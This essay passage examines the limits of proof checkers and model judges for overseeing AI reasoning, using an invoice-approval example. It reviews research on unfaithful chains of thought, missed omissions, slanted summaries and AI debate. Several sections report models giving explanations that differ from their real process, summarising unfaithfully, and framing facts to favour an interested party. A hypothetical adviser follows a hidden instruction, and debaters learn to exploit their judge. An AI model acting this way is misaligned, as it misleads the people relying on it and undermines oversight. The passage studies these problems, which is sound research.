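A chain of thought might recommend raising the firm's limit to £20,000 because paying suppliers faster is worth a slightly higher risk of fraud. If the manager values staff time at £30 an hour, the 400 hours saved each year are worth £12,000. A kernel can confirm that this exceeds an expected £9,000 in extra fraud. It can't show that £30 is the right value, or how much a small supplier's cash-flow problems should count against the firm's own losses.

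Checking can still prevent an argument from skipping a consideration. Courts that review sanctions ask whether the measure has a legitimate aim, whether it suits that aim, whether a milder measure would do, and whether the harm is proportionate. Heydari and Leowald propose that the kernel reject any analysis that omits one of these questions. A model could pass this check with poor answers to all four, so a person has to read the answers.

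Even the list of required stages can contain a judgement. For a test of the US Congress's power to regulate commerce, Heydari and Leowald would program the kernel so that if an activity is not economic, the regulation fails regardless of the other factors. This rule is a reading of the case law that a lawyer could contest, though they treat it as part of the argument's structure.

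## Arguments that mislead although every checked step is valid

In argument (c), a model added tax to an £8,000 invoice, found that the £9,600 total was under £10,000, and concluded that one signature was enough. The sum and the £10,000 rule are both correct, but the firm also requires two signatures on every invoice from a new supplier, and this supplier is new. Premise 1 of the case for a small checker, that it has examined every step on which the conclusion depends, fails here because the model never wrote one of those steps down.

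### Two readings of the same rule

On a strict reading, the argument assumes that one signature is enough for *every* invoice up to £10,000. The new-supplier clause makes that assumption false, so omitting the clause amounts to using a false premise, which a proof checker can't detect.

People rarely mean rules that strictly. They mean that one signature is enough for invoices up to £10,000 unless an exception applies. This version is true, but the conclusion no longer follows from it without the further premise that no exception applies. In Lean:

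```
theorem one_enough (Invoice : Type)
    (total : Invoice → Nat)
    (Exception OneEnough : Invoice → Prop)
    (rule : ∀ i, total i ≤ 10000 → ¬ Exception i → OneEnough i)
    (inv : Invoice) (amount : total inv = 9600)
    (clear : ¬ Exception inv) :
    OneEnough inv :=
  rule inv (by omega) clear
```

The assumption `clear` is that this invoice is not an exception. Lean rejects the proof without it because `rule` requires it. A checker can therefore reject proofs that omit this premise, provided the firm has already written its rules in this form. A translator that rewrites the rule for each argument could drop `¬ Exception i` and restore the false strict version.

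Establishing the premise that no exception applies is harder than requiring it. Suppose the firm makes exceptions for invoices from new suppliers and invoices for overseas payments. The reasoner then has to prove that the invoice is neither, and a kernel can check both proofs. But the kernel can't confirm that these are the firm's only exceptions. Somebody has to check the rules, and any memos amending them, for clauses the argument doesn't mention.

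### Why new information can overturn an everyday conclusion

Deductive logic is monotonic, which means that adding premises never removes a conclusion. McCarthy (1980) explains why in *The Need for Nonmonotonic Reasoning*. Each line of a proof is a premise or an axiom, or follows from earlier lines. No line depends on the absence of other premises, so a proof from one set of facts is also a proof from any larger set that includes them. The Lean theorem above stays valid when the manager learns that the supplier is new, but the manager can no longer use it because `clear` is false.

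Everyday reasoning is often non-monotonic, which means that new information can make us withdraw a conclusion without giving up the beliefs that led to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) gives the standard example. If you know only that Tweety is a bird, you infer that Tweety flies. When you learn that Tweety is a penguin, you take this back, though you still believe that Tweety is a bird and that birds usually fly. A manager would naturally read argument (c) in this way.

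McCarthy shows how hard it is to list the exceptions in advance. In *Missionaries and Cannibals*, another part of the same paper, someone has to get six people across a river in a boat that seats two. A solver suggests walking to a bridge, which the puzzle neither mentions nor rules out. If you exclude bridges, the solver suggests a helicopter. When you give the intended solution, the solver objects that the boat might leak.

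McCarthy's remedy, circumscription, assumes that a thing has a certain property only if the stated facts imply that it does. If the facts don't imply that something stops the boat, then under circumscription nothing does. In the invoice case, if the stated facts include the new-supplier clause and the supplier's status, the invoice has to count as an exception. If the reasoner leaves the clause out, circumscription implies that there are no exceptions, and "one signature is enough" follows. Lean can express circumscription, so a kernel could check that derivation as well, but the derivation would rest on the assumption that the stated facts are all the relevant ones, which McCarthy calls a conjecture. A convention makes this assumption safe in puzzles, but no such convention applies to real invoices.

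Databases rely on a similar shortcut. In the encyclopedia's example, a travel agent finds no direct flight from Oshkosh to Minsk in a database and tells the client that there isn't one. Many logic programs also treat a claim as false when they can't prove it. An invoice program built this way would treat a supplier as established if nobody had entered a start date. Requiring positive evidence, such as an invoice from the same supplier that the firm paid last year, would be safer.

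### Exceptions that somebody has written down

Several systems can represent exceptions. *LOGicalThought* (2025) labels its rules and declares which ones override others, so that a rule about penguins can override a rule about birds. In *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026), a language model translates a written policy into a logic program with conditions and exceptions. The program does not check any clause that the translation omits. The paper warns that the translation may not cover the whole policy, and that some of its own test policies have known gaps.

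In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested rules of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". Their company, Aethis, sells a rule engine for such cases. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered 61 of 68 questions about an invented law on certifying spacecraft, but got the other seven wrong in all ten repeats. A prompt that drew attention to the exemptions reduced wrongful rejections from seven to four but led to 20 wrongful approvals. By April, most of the original failures had disappeared, although the model's name had not changed.

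The company's engine matched the expected answer in all 225 test cases, which the paper attributes to the engine executing the formal rules exactly as written. Exact execution is an advantage when exceptions are nested, but it doesn't show that the formal rules include every clause of the original.

### Model judges and missing steps

A reader without a list of exceptions might ask another model whether an argument leaves anything out. Mittal and Arike (2026) tested model judges on a similar task in *C2-Faith*. They started with PRM800K, the human-labelled mathematics solutions behind "Let's Verify Step by Step", and kept 450 in which people had marked every step as correct and useful. They then made several damaged versions of each solution. In one, a language model replaced a single middle step with a plausible but illogical one. In the others, they deleted 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the middle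 steps at random.

The judges were GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini. Each had to decide whether a given step followed from the steps before it, find the illogical step in a whole solution, and rate a solution's completeness from 0 to 4.

| Result | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected the illogical step | 82.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
| Rejected the original, correct step | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
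| Found the exact illogical step in a whole solution | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |
| Reported an error in an undamaged solution | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |
| Average completeness rating, 70% of middle steps deleted | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.91 |

The judges were fairly good at assessing one step at a time. When given whole solutions, they falsely reported errors in 40% to 55% of the undamaged ones, so their error reports were much less reliable.

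The judges were worst at detecting missing steps. With 70% of the middle steps gone, every judge still gave a 3 or 4 to more than half the solutions. The reference rating was 2.17, but it came from GPT-4.1, which was given the original solution and the deleted steps, so the size of the overrating depends partly on one model's rating. The judges' insensitivity to missing steps doesn't depend on that rating. As deletions rose from 10% to 70%, o4-mini's average fell only from 3.75 to 2.91. All three judges date from 2025 and had one fixed prompt per task, so current models may do better.

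A proof assistant should handle these deletions well. The deleted steps were derivations, so a prover either fills the gap or leaves the next step unresolved. But nothing in argument (c) implies the new-supplier clause, so no prover could reconstruct it, and its absence leaves no gap between the steps.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied omissions of this second kind. They damaged notes of medical consultations by removing, adding or altering one fact. Judges saw the transcript and the note. Across eight judge setups, the judge rated the damaged note below the intact one 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when one had been removed, where guessing would give 50%. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found the same weakness in a simpler test. It also found that models did much better when placeholders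 marked the missing text, though inserting a placeholder requires already knowing where the gap is.

Rewording the question or polling several judges didn't solve the problem. Listing the facts in the transcript first, then checking the note for each one, helped but still missed most omissions. One version caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of intact notes. Another caught 36.9%, with false alarms on 6.2%.

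The method suits a firm's rules better than a conversation, because the rules are already divided into clauses. For each clause, a checker could require a proof either that the clause doesn't apply or that the invoice complies with it. A very simple program could confirm that no clause is missing a proof. A document with 40 clauses would need 40 short proofs, which would cover only the clauses in that document.

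### Whether the written reasons produced the answer

A chain of thought can also leave out what led the model to its answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set out four criteria for a faithful explanation:

- each step makes a difference to the answer;
- the answer depends on the stated reasoning and not on some hidden factor;
- the text includes every important cause; and
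- the reasoning meets the relevant standards, such as those of logic.

The paper does not take a firm position on the last one, since a model that reasons badly could still report its reasoning accurately. A kernel can help only with the fourth. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added numbers such as 36 and 59, researchers who traced its internal activity found that it partly relied on something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When asked how it got the answer, it described the standard method of carrying digits, which a kernel would accept as a valid calculation.

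Much of the evidence comes from experiments that plant an answer in the prompt. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the planted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. They add that such tests can overstate the problem.

For *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two experts labelled more than 1,000 chains from four models on logic, mathematics, biology and general facts. They judged that 185 of the 790 chains with correct answers (23%) were unfaithful, as were 204 of the 393 with wrong answers (52%). The most common signs of unfaithfulness were skipped steps and selective explanations. But the experts saw only the text, where a skipped step may be a harmless shortcut and a smooth invented justification would have passed, so the labels partly measure how well the chains were written.

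This may explain why later work disagrees. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) measured unfaithfulness numerically instead of using readers' labels, and found no consistent link between unfaithfulness and whether answers were correct. Results on difficulty also conflict. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem, and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) likewise concludes that difficulty affects whether the chain influences the answer. In Shen and colleagues' logic problems, however, 18% of chains were unfaithful on easy problems and 38% on hard ones. When a problem is hard, a model may depend more on its written reasoning and also write more broken reasoning.

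Shen and colleagues also compared eleven automatic detectors. Model judges generally did best, with F1 scores up to 79, but the best judge scored only 42 on Gemini 2.5 Flash's mathematics.

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, measured whether summaries match their sources and examined the reasoning behind them. They wrote 940 pairs of documents, identical except for the central claim, which models would accept in one version and reject in the other. Every model's summaries were less faithful for the version it would reject. The gap ranged from 3.8 percentage points to 32.3 points, with the largest gap for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some summaries reversed the claim without warning.

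Asking for a chain of thought often made this worse. Llama 3.1 70B's gap, for example, grew from 26.1 to 40.7 points. When GPT-4o altered a claim, its reasoning typically covered structure and style without mentioning the change. Claude's reasoning usually included an argument that the source was misinformation. Zahraei and colleagues consider Claude's pattern more dangerous because it looks responsible, but a reader could at least see the objection to the source.

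An instruction to be faithful helped most models but made five of the fifteen tested worse. The documents were artificial, with false claims written in the style of official research. Seven models summarized 328 real posts of health misinformation unfaithfully 37% to 46% of the time when asked directly, and 17% to 42% of the time when asked to reason first. Most of the unfaithful summaries softened the claim, and only two of the 4,592 responses reversed it. The gap was also close to zero on subjects where models had no strong beliefs, which probably include a firm's signature rules.

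### When the real reasons matter

A kernel accepts a valid proof even if the reasoning in it played no part in how the model reached its answer. This hardly matters for a theorem, because the theorem is true even if the model guessed the answer first and constructed the proof afterwards.

A correct calculation can still mislead when it is given as the reason for advice. Suppose a model recommends supplier A over supplier B to a manager and correctly calculates that A is £300 cheaper, but it recommends A because of an instruction, hidden from the manager, to favour A. The manager will probably assume that the model compared the suppliers fairly and found nothing seriously wrong with A. The calculation doesn't support that assumption, which depends on why the model recommended A. The stated reason also wouldn't help the manager predict what the model will recommend next time, when B is cheaper.

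People already rely on chains of thought to show how a model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers that used chains of thought, and 21.7% made claims that depended on the text reflecting the model's computation. Among papers on medical AI, 14 out of 35 did.

### True arguments for one side

An adviser with an interest in the outcome can mislead without saying anything false. Suppose a model advising a manager could find three true advantages of supplier A 99% of the time if A were the better choice, and 95% of the time if it were the worse one. A manager who was 50% confident that A was better, and then read three valid arguments for A, should become only about 51% confident. A kernel's approval of each argument wouldn't change this, because the manager's doubt is about what the model left out.

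In a strict formalisation, deriving "choose A" from three advantages also requires the premise that nothing outweighs them. This premise has the same form as "no exception applies", and a checker could require it. An adviser can get around this by listing the advantages and letting the manager draw the conclusion, so that the checker has no final step to reject.

*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested how models present facts when an institution wants a certain decision. In each of 160 scenarios, a model received three facts in favour and three against, all stipulated as true. It wrote two summaries for the person deciding, one neutral and one on behalf of an institution such as a lender that wanted more customers. The 12 model configurations rarely dropped unfavourable facts, and even the largest shift was equivalent to about one fact in every 11 summaries. They changed the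 order and wording more. Depending on the model, the share of pairs in which the favourable fact came first rose by 4 to 17 percentage points, and the wording became more flattering in every case. For example, calling a maximum cost of $8,900 "just $8,900" makes it sound small without changing the number.

The models kept nearly all the facts, which is reassuring, but they had only six, and leaving one out would have been conspicuous. JANUS doesn't test an adviser that searches hundreds of documents and so has far more freedom to choose which facts to include.

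### A second reasoner on the other side

A second model can argue the opposite case. This helps mainly because an omission is easy to prove once somebody has found it. A reasoner has to go through all the rules to show that no exception applies to the invoice, but an opponent can prove that one does using only the new-supplier clause and the date the supplier joined, and a kernel can check that proof. An opponent could also undercut the argument, for example by showing that the firm withdrew the £10,000 rule last month. It would then be unclear how many signatures the invoice needs.

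Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate without a proof checker. People chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When people instead read a single adviser, who argued for a right or a wrong answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. Having an opponent therefore helped, but people were still wrong about 42% of the time after reading both sides.

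Results with models as judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall may be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports more favourable results. Carro and colleagues review earlier experiments in which debate helped most when the debaters could read a source that the judge couldn't. They also cite a training experiment in which debate improved mathematical accuracy but the debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

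A kernel would limit that exploitation in disputes over whether a clause applies, because it rejects invalid objections however persuasive they sound. But it can't determine whether a lower price is worth slower delivery.

When the opponent finds no exception, the strength of that evidence also depends on how well it searches. Suppose that 10% of arguments like (c) omit an exception that matters, and that the opponent finds 90% of those exceptions. If it finds none in a particular argument, the chance that the argument still omits one is about 1.1%. If the opponent finds only 30% of such exceptions, perhaps because it is a copy of the first model and overlooks the same clauses, that chance is about 7.2%. An opponent that has never seen the memo with the new-supplier clause won't find that exception.
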